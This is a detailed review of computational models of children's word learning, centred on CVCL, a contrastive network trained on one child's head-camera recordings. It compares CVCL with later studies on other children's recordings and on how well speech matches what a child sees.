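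The preference for one name per object follows from the same formula, because a lexicon with a second name for the ball becomes less probable each time speakers say only "ball". The model also reproduces learning from one exposure and rapid learning from ambiguous scenes, without a separate mechanism for either. But Fazly and colleagues note that an earlier version was tested on only a small vocabulary and had to process all its data together, repeatedly, which a child cannot do.

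### What the learners were given

All these models are given information that a child has to work out. The model of Fazly and colleagues receives each utterance as separate words in their root forms, although a child hears continuous speech. It receives each scene as a list of symbols. For "Joe is quickly rolling a ball", the list includes symbols for Joe, rolling, the ball and even the meaning of "a". The researchers made these lists from a dictionary with one symbol for each word, so every candidate meaning already belonged to some word in the language.

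The model can find the right object because somebody has already divided the scene into whole objects. The list contains no symbol for half a ball or a stage of a ball. If it did, counting could not rule them out, just as it could not rule out Quine's rabbit stage. If the cup in the worked example had a handle that was always in view, the handle's column would be identical to the cup's, and "lorn" would be tied between them however many scenes the model counted.

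Fazly and colleagues explicitly assume that some attentional mechanism has narrowed the scene and that children can already form suitable concepts from what they see. The experiments with people simplify the scene similarly by showing separate objects on a plain background. Yu and Smith's students could have taken a word to name part of a picture, but the test offered only whole pictures as answers. So these studies show how a learner might choose among objects without a strong assumption about names, but they do not test whether the learner needs the whole-object assumption.

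Real scenes may also differ statistically from the data used for models and experiments. An abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography reports that the objects in infants' own field of view are distributed very differently from those in such data. In *The unrealized promise of infant statistical word–referent learning*, Smith, Suanda and Yu accept that models have shown only that this kind of learning could work in principle.

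A few early models started with less processed input. Roy and Pentland built one that found words in recorded speech to infants and matched them to video images, but each image showed a single object. Yu, Ballard and Aslin (2005) also started from continuous speech and used the speaker's body movements to help identify what the words referred to. *Learning word-referent mappings and concepts from raw inputs* (Vong and Lake) uses neural networks, which can learn from the images themselves without a list of the objects in them.

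## A network trained on one child's recordings

Most models of cross-situational learning start with scenes already divided into objects. In 2024, Vong and colleagues trained a network called CVCL (Child's View for Contrastive Learning) on video from a camera on one child's head and transcripts of what adults said to him. The video was not divided into objects, and nothing indicated which part of the picture the words referred to.

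### The recordings

The video comes from SAYCam, a collection of about 500 hours of head-camera recordings from three young children. Each child wore a camera on a headband for about two hours a week, starting at 6 to 8 months of age and stopping at 24 to 31 months (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021, *SAYCam*). The videos show everyday life at home and outdoors. When a child persistently refused to wear the camera, the family recorded with it placed nearby, so some videos do not show the child's view. The three children are an unusual sample, since none had siblings at the time and all had a mother who was a psychologist.

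Vong and colleagues used the recordings of Sam, a boy who lived near Adelaide, Australia. Wang, Vong and colleagues had already trained language models on his transcripts in *Finding Structure in One Child's Linguistic Experience* (2023). More of his recorded speech had been transcribed, as a share of the total, than that of the other two children. Sam was diagnosed with autism at age 3, after the recordings ended. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* (Vong and Lake, 2026) cites research that found only limited differences between what caregivers say to autistic and to typically developing toddlers. Sam's own behaviour could still have affected the data, because the camera moved with his head.

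Wang and colleagues report that some transcript entries ran many sentences together and covered minutes of video. They used software to split these entries into sentences, then spread the sentences evenly over the time each entry covered, so the recorded time of a sentence is sometimes a guess. They kept what Sam's parents said and left out his own speech.

To make training examples for CVCL, the researchers took five frames a second from the start of each utterance until the next one began, up to 32 frames. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, report 37,486 utterances and 600,285 frames, or about 16 frames per utterance. These come from 61 hours of video recorded when Sam was 6 to 25 months old.

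The pairs are noisy. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) found that the thing a parent mentions is often missing from the paired frame, although it may appear shortly afterwards.

The 61 hours of recordings cover about 1% of Sam's waking time over the 19 months, assuming he was awake for half of the roughly 13,900 hours. Vong and colleagues estimate that the 225,000 words in the training set are between 0.8% and 2.2% of the words he heard. This seems too low, because they assume that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, which would put the share over 19 months between 2% and 7%.

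### The two encoders

CVCL has two networks, one for images and one for words, called encoders because they turn their input into embeddings. The researchers first trained the image encoder, a convolutional network, only on Sam's video, without words.

*Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (Orhan and Lake, 2023) reports on several networks trained without labels on 194 hours of Sam's video, about three times as much as the part with usable transcripts. The training program makes altered copies of a frame, for example by cropping it in different ways, and adjusts the network until the copies have similar embeddings. On average, the best networks did about 70% as well on a range of visual tasks as a similar network trained on the photographs in ImageNet.

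An encoder of this kind has inductive biases, but none of them is about objects or names. Some are present from the start. Orhan and Lake list tendencies to build complex features out of simpler ones and to treat a pattern alike wherever it appears in the picture. The small filters of a convolutional network add a preference for combining pixels that lie close together. The altered copies add another bias by teaching the network which differences to ignore. Wang and colleagues left random colour changes out of their own training because a network that saw a red cup turned green could not learn what "red" means.

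After training the image encoder on the video, Vong and colleagues froze all its weights except those in a final layer, which maps the encoder's output into the embedding space also used for words.

The word encoder is much simpler. Every word in the vocabulary has its own embedding of 512 numbers, and the embedding of an utterance is the average of its words' embeddings. Word order makes no difference, so "the cat is on the chair" and "the chair is on the cat" have the same embedding.

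Because of the averaging, the network also has no information about which word in an utterance matters. If a parent says "You need a spoon" while a spoon is in view, training moves the embeddings of all four words towards that frame. But "you" and "a" also occur with thousands of other frames, which pull them in many directions. "Spoon" occurs mostly when Sam is eating, so its frames pull it in a more consistent direction. This is cross-situational learning, but the network keeps no table of words and objects.

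### The contrastive loss

On each pass through the data, the training program picks one frame at random for each utterance. It then processes the pairs in batches, contrasting each frame's utterance with the others in the batch.

Let **v**ᵢ be the embedding of frame i and **u**ᵢ the embedding of the utterance that goes with it, both scaled to length 1 so that their product is the cosine similarity. For a batch of N pairs, Vong and Lake give the loss in two halves:

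frame loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(**v**ᵢ · **u**ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(**v**ᵢ · **u**ⱼ / τ) ]

utterance loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(**u**ᵢ · **v**ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(**u**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ / τ) ]

total loss = ½ × frame loss + ½ × utterance loss

In the frame loss, the sum over j runs over every utterance in the batch, so the fraction is the probability of picking the right utterance for a given frame. In the utterance loss, the sum runs over every frame, so the fraction is the probability of picking the right frame for a given utterance. The temperature τ controls how much a small difference in similarity counts. CVCL uses 0.07, according to Silva and colleagues.

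Suppose a batch has two pairs. In one, a parent says "throw the ball" and the frame shows a ball. In the other, a parent says "there's the kitty" and the frame shows a cat. Early in training, the similarities might be as follows.

| | "throw the ball" | "there's the kitty" |
|---|---|---|
| Frame with the ball | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Frame with the cat | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a temperature of 0.1, which keeps the arithmetic simple, dividing by τ turns these into 6, 4, 5 and 5.

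| Starting from | Probability of the right match | −log of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Frame with the ball | e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁴) = 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Frame with the cat | e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁵) = 0.50 | 0.69 |
| "throw the ball" | e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁵) = 0.73 | 0.31 |
| "there's the kitty" | e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁴) = 0.73 | 0.31 |

The frame loss is the average of 0.13 and 0.69, which is 0.41. The utterance loss is 0.31, and the total is 0.36. If all four similarities were equal, the total would be 0.69. If training raised the similarity of both correct pairs to 0.7 and lowered the similarity of both wrong pairs to 0.3, the total would fall to 0.02.

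The cat frame is currently as close to the wrong utterance as to the right one, so the loss pushes the cat frame and "throw the ball" apart about twice as strongly as it does the ball frame and "there's the kitty".

If a frame and an utterance did not occur together, this loss treats that as evidence that they do not match, which is often wrong. If a batch contains two utterances about the ball, the loss pushes each one away from the other's frame, even though both frames show a ball. The method works only because these false mismatches are rarer than true ones.

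### Results on Sam's own surroundings

Vong and colleagues tested CVCL by having it match a word to one of four frames. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The test frames came from a set that Orhan, Gupta and Lake had compiled from Sam's videos for *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020). The set had about 58,000 frames in 26 classes. Vong and colleagues adapted it to 22 concepts that Sam both saw and heard about, such as "ball", "crib" and "kitchen", with 100 trials for each. They ran the same test on four other models, and also tested all five on photographs of 64 kinds of object against a white background.

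| Model | Difference from CVCL | Sam's frames, % correct | White background, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVCL | | 61.6 | 34.7 |
| Shuffled | Utterances paired with the wrong frames | 26.7 | 25.6 |
| Random features | Image encoder left untrained | 38.0 | 23.4 |
| CLIP | 400 million captioned images from the web | 66.7 | 99.4 |
| Labelled classifier | Category labels in place of speech | 81.6 | 90.7 |

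The shuffled model was trained on the same frames and utterances as CVCL, but they were paired incorrectly. It could still learn which words are common and what Sam's house looks like. It scored close to chance, so CVCL's success must depend on which words occurred with which frames.

The model with random features had the correct pairings, but its image encoder kept its random starting weights. It scored 38.0%, so the pairings are of limited use without good visual features. It partly learned a few concepts, including "sand" and "car". Orhan and Lake found that an untrained network groups pictures mainly by overall colour, which may be enough to recognize a sandpit.

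The network did nearly as well without separately trained visual features, scoring 58.3% when Vong and colleagues trained all of it from scratch on the paired frames and utterances. Two other changes also made little difference. A version whose word encoder took account of word order scored 58.9%, and another that used only one frame per utterance scored 59.3%.

CLIP is a similar contrastive network that learned from captioned pictures on the web. It had several orders of magnitude more data than CVCL but scored only 5.1 points higher on Sam's frames, and CVCL came within 5 points of it on 11 of the 22 concepts. This suggests that much of CVCL's shortfall comes from the difficulty of the test. But CVCL had an advantage, because it had learned from the same house, garden and toys that appeared in the test, while CLIP was not trained on Sam's videos.

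Some of the difficulty comes from overlapping categories. A frame labelled "floor" may also show a table, and "floor" is hard to tell from "ground". Vong and colleagues therefore made a second test with 15 mutually exclusive categories. Silva and colleagues retrained CVCL, and it averaged 70.2% on this test. It scored 94% on "car", "computer" and "crib", but only 29% on "basket", 26% on "foot" and 23% on "hand". The higher average does not isolate the effect of overlap, since the shorter list also leaves out hard words such as "toy".

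### How much a label is worth

The labelled classifier used the same image encoder as CVCL but learned from frames that people had sorted by category. Its score of 81.6% shows that the encoder's features already separate most of the 22 concepts. Most of the 20-point gap between the two models therefore comes from learning from ordinary speech, in which parents mention things that are out of view and use many words that don't name anything in the picture.

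To measure this disadvantage, Vong and colleagues trained the classifier with fewer labels. It scored 77.2% with 10% of the labels and 65.9% with 1%, still slightly above CVCL. They then compared the number of labelled frames in the 1% set with the number of times the corresponding words occurred in the parents' speech, and estimated that one labelled example is worth at least seven from natural speech.

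This ratio is a rough estimate for one child and one image encoder. It also averages over very different words, since a parent who says "crib" is more likely to be near a crib than a parent who says "hand" is to be looking at a hand. And a child never gets the labelled data, because even pointing leaves it unclear what a word names.

Vong and colleagues conclude that 10 to about 100 natural examples can be enough to learn many early words. This range refers to the number of examples in the recordings, and the network went through each of them many times.

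### Pictures of unfamiliar objects

A high score on Sam's frames does not show that CVCL had learned a word for a kind of thing. Most of the frames labelled "crib" probably show Sam's own crib, so a network could do well by treating "crib" as the name of that one object. Similarly, the family had two cats, according to Sullivan and colleagues, and these presumably appear in many of the frames labelled "cat". Markman's taxonomic assumption is about the further step of extending a word from one thing to others of the same kind.

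The photographs on a white background test this step. They show single objects that were never in Sam's videos, although all 64 names occurred in the transcripts. CVCL scored 34.7%, well below its result on Sam's frames but above the shuffled model's 25.6%. CVCL was right more than half the time for 16 of the 64 objects.

CVCL scored between 25% and 50% on another 42 words, which Vong and colleagues describe as above chance. Some of these may still be words it had not learned, because a model that guessed would also score above 25% on about half of the objects. CVCL scored above 25% on 58 of the 64, which is far too many to be luck overall.

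The results also varied from picture to picture. CVCL always chose the right picture for "butterfly" when the target was its best example, but only 13% of the time when it was the worst. For "spoon", accuracy ranged from 60% to zero. The number of training examples ranged from 481 for "ball" to 3 for words such as "kayak", "pizza" and "desk".

CLIP and the labelled classifier both scored above 90%, but they had trained on pictures of this type. Both the objects and the style of picture were unfamiliar to CVCL, and the test doesn't separate their effects on its errors. A child tested with such pictures may face a similar change, although many children have seen picture books. The results show at most that CVCL can extend some words beyond the examples it learned from, but much less reliably than it recognizes things in Sam's home.

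### The layout of words and images

Vong and colleagues also looked at whether the words and images were arranged similarly in the embedding space. If frames of cars are closer to frames of roads than to frames of balls, the word "car" should also be closer to "road" than to "ball".

For each of the 22 concepts, the researchers averaged the embeddings of 100 labelled frames to get a typical image. They then correlated the similarities between these images with the similarities between the corresponding words, across all 231 pairs. The correlation was 0.37, reliably above zero, but the image similarities accounted for only about 14% of the variation in the word similarities. Neither the shuffled model nor the one with random features showed such a relationship.

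The loss itself encourages some of this match, because it draws each word towards the frames it occurs with. If every word ended up exactly on top of its typical image, the two layouts would be identical. The correlation is therefore better read as a measure of how far training had progressed than as separate evidence that the network understands how concepts relate. Consistent with this, accuracy tended to be lower for concepts whose word lay farther from its typical image (r = −0.65).

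Concepts that looked very different from one frame to the next were also harder for the network (r = −0.48). "Toy" covers many different objects, while Sam's crib always looked much the same. Still, the network could link one word to things that looked different. Although "stairs" has only one embedding, the frames closest to it formed two clusters, one of wooden stairs indoors and one of blue stairs outside. "Puzzle" similarly covered alphabet puzzles and animal puzzles. The network was not designed to divide concepts into subtypes.

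### How its training differs from a child's experience

One of the four main differences Vong and colleagues name between CVCL and a child is that CVCL learns from still frames, while a child sees events unfold. Their tests covered only nouns, but they expect this difference to matter most for verbs and abstract words. For example, a frame of a ball in the air looks much the same whether somebody is throwing it or catching it.

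The network also receives transcripts instead of sound. This makes its task easier because the words are already separated, but harder because transcripts leave out emphasis and intonation, including the focus that guided two-year-olds in the experiments by Brody and colleagues.

A more serious difference is repetition. Sam lived through each moment once, but CVCL went through the recordings up to 400 times, according to Jiang and colleagues. At 400 passes, the 225,000 transcribed words amount to 90 million. On the researchers' own assumptions, Sam would have heard between 3 and 11 million words in those 19 months. The network therefore processed far more words than Sam heard, though with far less variety.

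Jiang and colleagues' version of CVCL scored 57.3% after the usual training, which makes 400 passes over shuffled data. When it trained on the recordings only once, in their original order, it scored 27.5%, close to chance. The drop reflects both the change in order and the reduction in training, since a single pass provides only 1/400 as much. When the network also replayed earlier material from a memory, so that it trained on each item about six times, it scored 36.4%.

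They then built a model called BabyCL, which also receives the recordings in order. It groups the video into events of about three minutes, replays parts of them, and learns from video without speech as well as from video paired with utterances. With the same number of updates as the simpler replay model, it scored 43.4%. A network can therefore learn some words from a child's experience in its natural order, but it needs to replay earlier recordings, and so far it learns much less than CVCL. BabyCL also has a large memory, which by default can hold the equivalent of 60% of the video. With a memory of 12%, it scored 38.5%.

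Finally, CVCL cannot act. A one-year-old can pick up a toy, turn it over, or hold it out to a parent and wait for its name. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that the network benefits indirectly from Sam's actions and attention, which affected what the camera recorded and what his parents talked about. If he turned towards a ball and his mother named it, the ball was already in the frame, so CVCL did not have to work out where to look.

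## Whether the result holds for other children and other recordings

CVCL learned from one boy's recordings and did well mainly on pictures from those recordings, so its success could depend on something unusual about Sam's home or the way his parents talked. Researchers have since trained similar networks on other children's recordings, and the results at first seem to conflict.

### The other SAYCam children

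When Vong and colleagues built CVCL, only part of Sam's video had usable transcripts, because people had to type them. Vong and Lake later used speech recognition software to transcribe all roughly 500 hours from the three SAYCam children. This gave them 266,000 utterances for training, about seven times as many as CVCL had. The software often confused one speaker with another, so they kept everyone's speech, including the child's own.

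They first checked whether machine transcripts are good enough. A network trained on such transcripts of the videos used for CVCL scored 56.9% on the test of 22 concepts from Sam's surroundings, compared with CVCL's 61.6%. The new network also had a different type of image encoder, so the transcripts may not account for the whole difference.

CVCL's training and test frames came from the same set of videos. To see whether this mattered, Vong and Lake trained another network only on Sam's other videos, and it scored 57.1%. The network can therefore recognize things in videos that it never saw paired with speech. But the second training set had more than twice as many utterances (91,953 against 39,649), which may have made up for some loss of accuracy. The image encoder's own training, which used Sam's video without words, may also have included the test videos. Both sets of videos also showed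 Sam's house and toys, so the test did not cover a new child or home.

Training on all of Sam's transcribed video, about 3.5 times as much data as CVCL had, raised the score only to 63.2%. Vong and Lake suggest either that more video of the same home adds little, or that some of the test categories are hard for any model. The second explanation has some support, since even CLIP did only slightly better on this test.

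They then trained a separate network for each child. The new test covered 41 words that all three children heard, such as "banana", "knee" and "sock". Each network was tested on frames from its own child's videos. The last column below, calculated from Vong and Lake's counts, shows how often an utterance closely matched what was in view, according to CLIP.

| Child | Training utterances | Correct, % | Utterances that closely match the view, % |
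|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | 122,571 | 51 | 13.5 |
| Y | 71,101 | 49 | 10.0 |
| A | 72,810 | 43 | 9.9 |

All three networks scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. The amount of speech cannot explain why the network for child A did worst, because child Y's network had slightly less. After watching some of the videos, Vong and Lake suggested that A's parents often talked to each other about things the child could not see. The last column gives this plausible explanation little support, since the figures for A and Y are almost the same. But those figures come from only 38 of A's videos and 34 of Y's, so they don't rule it out.

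The test was easier than recognizing things in an average frame. The researchers used CLIP to label each frame and then removed the wrong labels by hand, which favours frames where the object is easy to see. For Sam, some of the test videos also overlapped with the training videos. Vong and Lake did not test any network on another child's frames. The method worked in three homes, but a network trained on video from one might not recognize a ball in another.

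### How often speech matches what a child sees

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, examined how often children get a useful example at all. They measured visual-linguistic alignment, which is how well what is said matches what is in view at that moment. They used 325 hours of speech from the families of 19 children in BabyView, a newer collection of head-camera recordings.

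For each utterance, the researchers used CLIP to compare the words with one frame per second and kept the highest similarity score. They counted an utterance as highly aligned if this score was at least 0.24. To check the score against human judgment, they asked 80 adults to match utterances with frames, choosing from four options each time. The adults did better when the score was higher, and at a score of about 0.25 they were right half the time.

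On average, 12.64% of adults' utterances were highly aligned, with the share ranging from about 8% in some families to 16% in others. "There's your green chair" typically scored high, while "when we go back to Ohio, you'll see lots of cows" scored low.

The true share may be somewhat higher. CLIP gave low scores to some pairs that people could match, and it ignored the edges of each frame, where the page of a picture book often is. The researchers also looked only at frames from during the utterance, so they missed a ball that came into view two seconds later. CLIP also made errors in the other direction, such as giving a fairly high score to "Should I get you a fork?" in a kitchen with no fork in sight.

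These figures don't conflict with the SAYCam results. Vong and Lake used the same version of CLIP and the same threshold, and 13.5% of the utterances they checked for Sam passed it. They compared each utterance with one random frame rather than the best-matching one, and they included children's speech, which Tan and colleagues found to be less aligned than adults' speech. Both choices should lower the figure, so Sam's recordings were probably better aligned than those of the average BabyView family. Even so, only about one in seven of his utterances clearly matched the view, and a network still learned many words from his recordings.

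### A larger set of recordings

*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, May 2026) reported a much less encouraging result. The researchers trained networks on 863 hours of BabyView video from 31 children and compared them with networks trained on three other collections. Ego4D contains video from cameras worn by adults, HowTo instructional videos, and COCO-MC photographs with descriptive captions. The researchers used the same number of words from each collection and similar numbers of images.

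To measure alignment, they calculated CLIP's similarity scores for the real pairs of images and text, then shuffled the text and calculated the scores again. If P is the distribution of scores for the real pairs, Q the distribution for the shuffled pairs and M the average of the two, then:

alignment = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

This quantity, called the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 if the real pairs score just like random ones and 1 if the two sets of scores do not overlap.

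The main network, CLIP+, uses contrastive learning as CVCL does, but between contrastive training steps its two encoders keep learning from images alone and text alone. In the word tests, it had to choose which of two pictures matched a noun or an adjective, so guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Alignment | Nouns, % correct | Nouns and adjectives, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 77.5 | 68.8 |
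| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 59.8 | 60.6 |
| Adults' head cameras | 0.017 | 49.7 | 50.2 |
| BabyView | 0.012 | 52.0 | 53.4 |

The BabyView network hardly did better than guessing. A second type of network, which learns to write captions, did no better when trained on BabyView (51.2% for nouns and adjectives).

An alignment of 0.012 looks as if speech and video had almost nothing to do with each other, but the measure is always low when good matches are rare. Suppose that one pair in eight scores higher than any random pair, and the other seven score just like random pairs. Then P puts 1/8 of its weight on high scores, Q puts none there and M puts 1/16 there:

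½ [1/8 × log₂ 2 + 7/8 × log₂(14/15)] + ½ log₂(16/15) ≈ 0.07

The researchers measured an alignment of 0.059 for BabyView when they replaced CLIP with a stronger image model. Tan and colleagues found that roughly one utterance in eight matched the view, and one would expect about this alignment at that rate.

### What happens when captions are shuffled

The four collections differ in much more than alignment. To isolate its effect, Lin and colleagues moved some of the photographs' captions to the wrong pictures. This changed only the pairing of pictures and words.

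| Captions on the wrong picture | Nouns, % correct | Nouns and adjectives, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5 | 68.8 |
| 25% | 76.8 | 67.8 |
| 50% | 76.1 | 65.3 |
| 75% | 71.5 | 64.3 |
| All | 49.4 | 49.2 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that poor alignment causes poor word learning. The experiment shows that it can, but also that this kind of network can learn despite many mismatches. With 75% of captions on the wrong picture, it still got 71.5% of the nouns right. Most of the drop in accuracy came between 75% and 100% mismatched, and the researchers tested no level in between. If one BabyView utterance in eight matches the view, 87.5% are mismatched, which is within that untested range.

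Alignment alone also doesn't easily explain the result for instructional videos. Lin and colleagues measured alignment in five ways, and HowTo fell between the photographs with 25% of captions shuffled and those with 75% shuffled. Yet the HowTo network scored 59.8% on nouns, well below the 71.5% for the network trained on photographs with 75% of captions shuffled. Something else about video must make it harder to learn from or worse preparation for this test. For example, video frames are often cluttered, and they look less like the test pictures than photographs do.

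### Why the two sets of results differ

The SAYCam networks learned many words, and the BabyView network learned almost none that its test could detect. But the tests were very different.

| | Vong and Lake | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | Four | Two |
| Wrong choices | Things from other categories, picked at random | For nouns, a similar thing, such as a spoon for "fork" |
| Pictures | Frames from the child's own videos | Computer-generated pictures, some realistic and some cartoons |
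| Words | 22 or 41 common ones | From words that occurred once to words that occurred over 512 times |
| Training data | One child | 31 children pooled |

The scores look more similar than they are because CVCL's test had four choices and the BabyView network's had two. If a network knows some of the words and guesses the rest, CVCL's 61.6% means that it knew about 49% of the words and would have scored about 74% with two choices. On the same assumption, the BabyView network's 52.0% on nouns means that it knew about 4%.

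Unfamiliar pictures probably explain much more of the gap. When Vong and colleagues tested CVCL on photographs of objects against a white background, its score fell to 34.7%. This corresponds to knowing 13% of the words, or to scoring about 56% with two choices. CVCL therefore loses most of its advantage on pictures that do not come from Sam's videos.

Lin and colleagues also made a better comparison by giving both networks the same tests, from an earlier set called DevBench that is based on experiments with children. On the two-choice word test, CVCL scored 59.2% and the BabyView network 57.0%. On a four-choice vocabulary test, CVCL scored 27.7% and the BabyView network 30.0%. The two-choice test has only 75 trials, so neither network is clearly better. The network trained on captioned photographs scored 96.1% on the same trials, so a network of this size can recognize the pictures with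 suitable training.

The BabyView network still needs to be tested on frames from BabyView. Lin and colleagues did not do this, so the network may be able to match many words to things in the children's own homes.

The network trained on captioned photographs beat the others on both rare and common nouns, and its lead was larger for common ones. Rare words therefore can't explain why BabyView was worse training data than captions. They may still explain part of the difference from CVCL, whose test used only words that Sam heard often.

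Nobody has separately tested how the similar wrong choices affect scores. They must make the test harder, since a network that has learned only that forks belong in kitchens will confuse a fork with a spoon. But the network trained on photographs scored 77.5% with the same choices.

The effect of pooling recordings from different children is also unknown. The BabyView network trained on 1.12 million words, about five times as many as CVCL, but only about 36,000 words per child, less than a sixth of what CVCL had from Sam. One child's recordings show the same crib again and again, which should make "crib" easier to learn, while recordings from 31 children show many different cribs, which should eventually help a network recognize new ones. To find out which matters more, researchers would have to train the same network on equal amounts of data from one child and from many, and give both versions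 the same tests.

It seems most likely that these networks can connect words with things in a particular child's surroundings, but that little of what they learn carries over to other kinds of pictures. If so, they learn less than the scores on Sam's frames suggest, but more than the BabyView scores suggest.

Lin and colleagues have set a public challenge to find out whether better learning methods can close the gap without better data. Entrants may train only on BabyView and must try to beat the networks described here. As of early December 2026, no published entry seems to have closed the gap. Other new methods, including *GAVAGAI* (2026) and the object-based network of Silva and colleagues, use Sam's recordings instead.

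### Learning from the recordings in order

All these networks went through their training data many times, which a child cannot do. Vong and Lake's did so up to 100 times and CLIP+ up to 30. Jiang and colleagues trained BabyCL on Sam's recordings in chronological order. It did worse on his frames than CVCL but better than a simpler model that also replayed earlier recordings.

Jiang and colleagues attribute BabyCL's lead over the simpler model to its grouping of the video into events and its additional learning from images alone, but they did not test these separately. The simpler model learned only from frames paired with speech, while BabyCL could also use the many hours of Sam's video that have no transcript.

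Better vision seems to be part of the explanation. The researchers froze each image encoder and trained a simple classifier on top of it, using labelled frames from 24 categories. The classifier was right 45.7% of the time with BabyCL's encoder and 29.3% with the simpler model's, compared with 60.2% for CVCL's. Two other design choices mattered much less than the size of the memory. BabyCL scored about the same whether a quarter, half or three quarters of each training batch consisted of frames paired with speech. It also made little difference which old material the program deleted when the memory was full.

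Learning in order reduced accuracy less on a test with two-word phrases. Given a frame from SAYCam, the network had to choose between phrases such as "wash cup" and "fill cup". BabyCL was right 61.0% of the time and CVCL 63.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

In a harder test, the networks had to match two phrases to two pictures. BabyCL got both right in 12.9% of trials and CVCL in 11.5%. Guessing separately for each picture would get both right 25% of the time, so both networks must usually have chosen the same phrase for both pictures. They could rarely use whatever they had learned about the individual words to tell the two scenes apart. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless take BabyCL's higher score as a sign that its knowledge is more stable.

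## What a network attaches a word to when no objects are given to it

CVCL, the network that learned words from Sam's recordings, turns each video frame into a single embedding. When a parent says "throw the ball" in the garden, training moves the embedding of those words closer to the embedding of the whole frame, which reflects the grass and the fence as well as the ball. CVCL may have connected "ball" with the ball, a part of it, its surface or the garden. A child who follows Markman's whole-object assumption would first guess that the word means the whole ball.

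### Why choosing between frames cannot settle it

Suppose three networks learn from frames of a red ball on a lawn. One learns to match "ball" to frames with a ball in them, another to frames with a shiny red surface, and the third to frames with grass. A researcher then tests each network on which of four frames matches "ball". One frame shows the ball on the lawn, and the others show a kitchen, a crib and a staircase. All three networks choose the right frame, so they get the same score.

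The wrong choices in CVCL's test were frames from other categories, and some of them probably had surroundings similar to those in the correct frame. A network that had learned to match words only to surroundings would sometimes choose those frames by mistake. But nobody controlled what else was in the frames, so the score of 61.6% does not show how much CVCL relied on the surroundings.

The photographs of objects on a white background are a better test because they contain no garden or kitchen. CVCL scored above chance on these, so it must have connected at least some words with the objects themselves. But a photograph of a whole car also contains its wheels and paint, so this test cannot show whether CVCL connected the word "car" with the whole object, its parts or its material.

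A test that could would have to put the candidates in different pictures.

| Contrast | Picture with the object | Picture with the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Object or background | A ball on a kitchen floor | The lawn from the training videos, with no ball |
| Object or part | A car with its wheels missing | A wheel by itself |
| Object or material | A metal chair | Pieces of wood, if the chairs in training were wooden |

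The test needs to show a car without wheels, because a network that had connected "car" with wheels would also accept a complete car. The researcher should repeat the test with unrelated words, in case the network favours one of the pictures whatever the word is. Soja and her colleagues made a similar check by asking children which items they would like to play with.

This would show what a network had learned from many examples, but the whole-object assumption concerns a child's first guess, so testing it would require a new word. If a researcher added "dax" to CVCL's vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding, using one frame of an unfamiliar toy on a rug, CVCL would apply "dax" to whatever pictures its image encoder places close to that frame. If the encoder represented the rug more strongly than the toy, CVCL would apply "dax" to rugs. Nothing in the word encoder favours objects,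 so a preference for them on the first exposure would have to come from the image encoder.

### Where CVCL locates a word

Vong and colleagues looked inside CVCL with a method called Grad-CAM, which maps the regions of a frame that contribute most to its match with a word. The last convolutional layer records how active each of many learned features is at each position on a coarse grid. Grad-CAM calculates how much the match would improve if a feature were more active, then uses the average over all positions as that feature's weight:

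weight of feature k = average over positions of ∂ cos(**v**, **u**) / ∂Fₖ(position)

map(position) = Σₖ weight of feature k × Fₖ(position)

Here **v** is the frame's embedding, **u** is the word's embedding and Fₖ is the activity of feature k. The map is bright wherever features that favour the word are active.

The bright region stayed on the object across different views for "ball" and "car", but sometimes fell elsewhere for "cat" and "paper". The researchers published eight maps for each of these words and chose frames in which the object was clearly visible without filling the picture. They did not report how often the bright region fell on the object, so the comparison between words is rough. The maps are good evidence that CVCL did not simply connect "ball" and "car" with backgrounds. They provide little evidence about parts or materials, since a bright spot on a ball could reflect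 its shape, its colour or a stripe.

CVCL wrongly connected "hand" with sand because Sam's parents mostly said the word while he was playing with sand. Since "hand" and "sand" both occurred with frames of sand, their embeddings ended up similar. A preference for whole objects would have counted against sand, but not against a bucket or a spade. Hearing "hand" in more varied situations would also have helped. Sam could feel a parent take his hand, which the video does not record.

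Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this more directly in *BabyVLM-V2* by testing whether models can locate a named object within a frame. Their model was trained on the recordings of all three SAYCam children and then on about 12,300 examples of this task. It was right 37.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, 87.3% for adults and 85.2% for GPT-5. When the researchers replaced the parents' speech with captions written by GPT-4o and retrained the model, its score rose only to 38.3%, so poorly matched speech cannot be the main reason for the low score. Unlike CVCL, the model had to answer in language, which may account for some of its errors.

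### What the design already favours

CVCL is given no definition of an object, but its design and training still make some ways of dividing up a picture easier to learn than others.

| Built in | Effect | Does it favour objects? |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Combines neighbouring pixels first | It favours compact regions, including parts and patches of texture |
| Image patches, in transformer networks | Divide the picture into a grid of squares | No, the grid cuts across objects |
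| Treating a pattern alike wherever it appears | Separates a thing from its position | No, it does the same for textures |
| Matching crops of one frame | Gives different pieces of a picture similar embeddings | Yes, if one object fills most of the picture |
| One embedding per frame | Mixes everything in view | No, it favours the scene if anything |
| Words already separated | Supplies "ball" as a unit | No |

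The choice between convolution and patches seems to matter little. Orhan and Lake trained both kinds of network on SAYCam video, and all but the smallest did about equally well, even though the patch-based networks had to learn which patches were next to each other.

The effect of matching crops depends on the pictures. *Understanding Self-Supervised Pretraining with Part-Aware Representation Learning* (2023) explains the method as matching parts to a whole. Two crops of a typical ImageNet photograph might show a dog's ear and its back, and giving them similar embeddings teaches the network to group parts of the same object. In a cluttered living room, one crop might show a ball and the other a sofa, so the network would learn to group two different objects.

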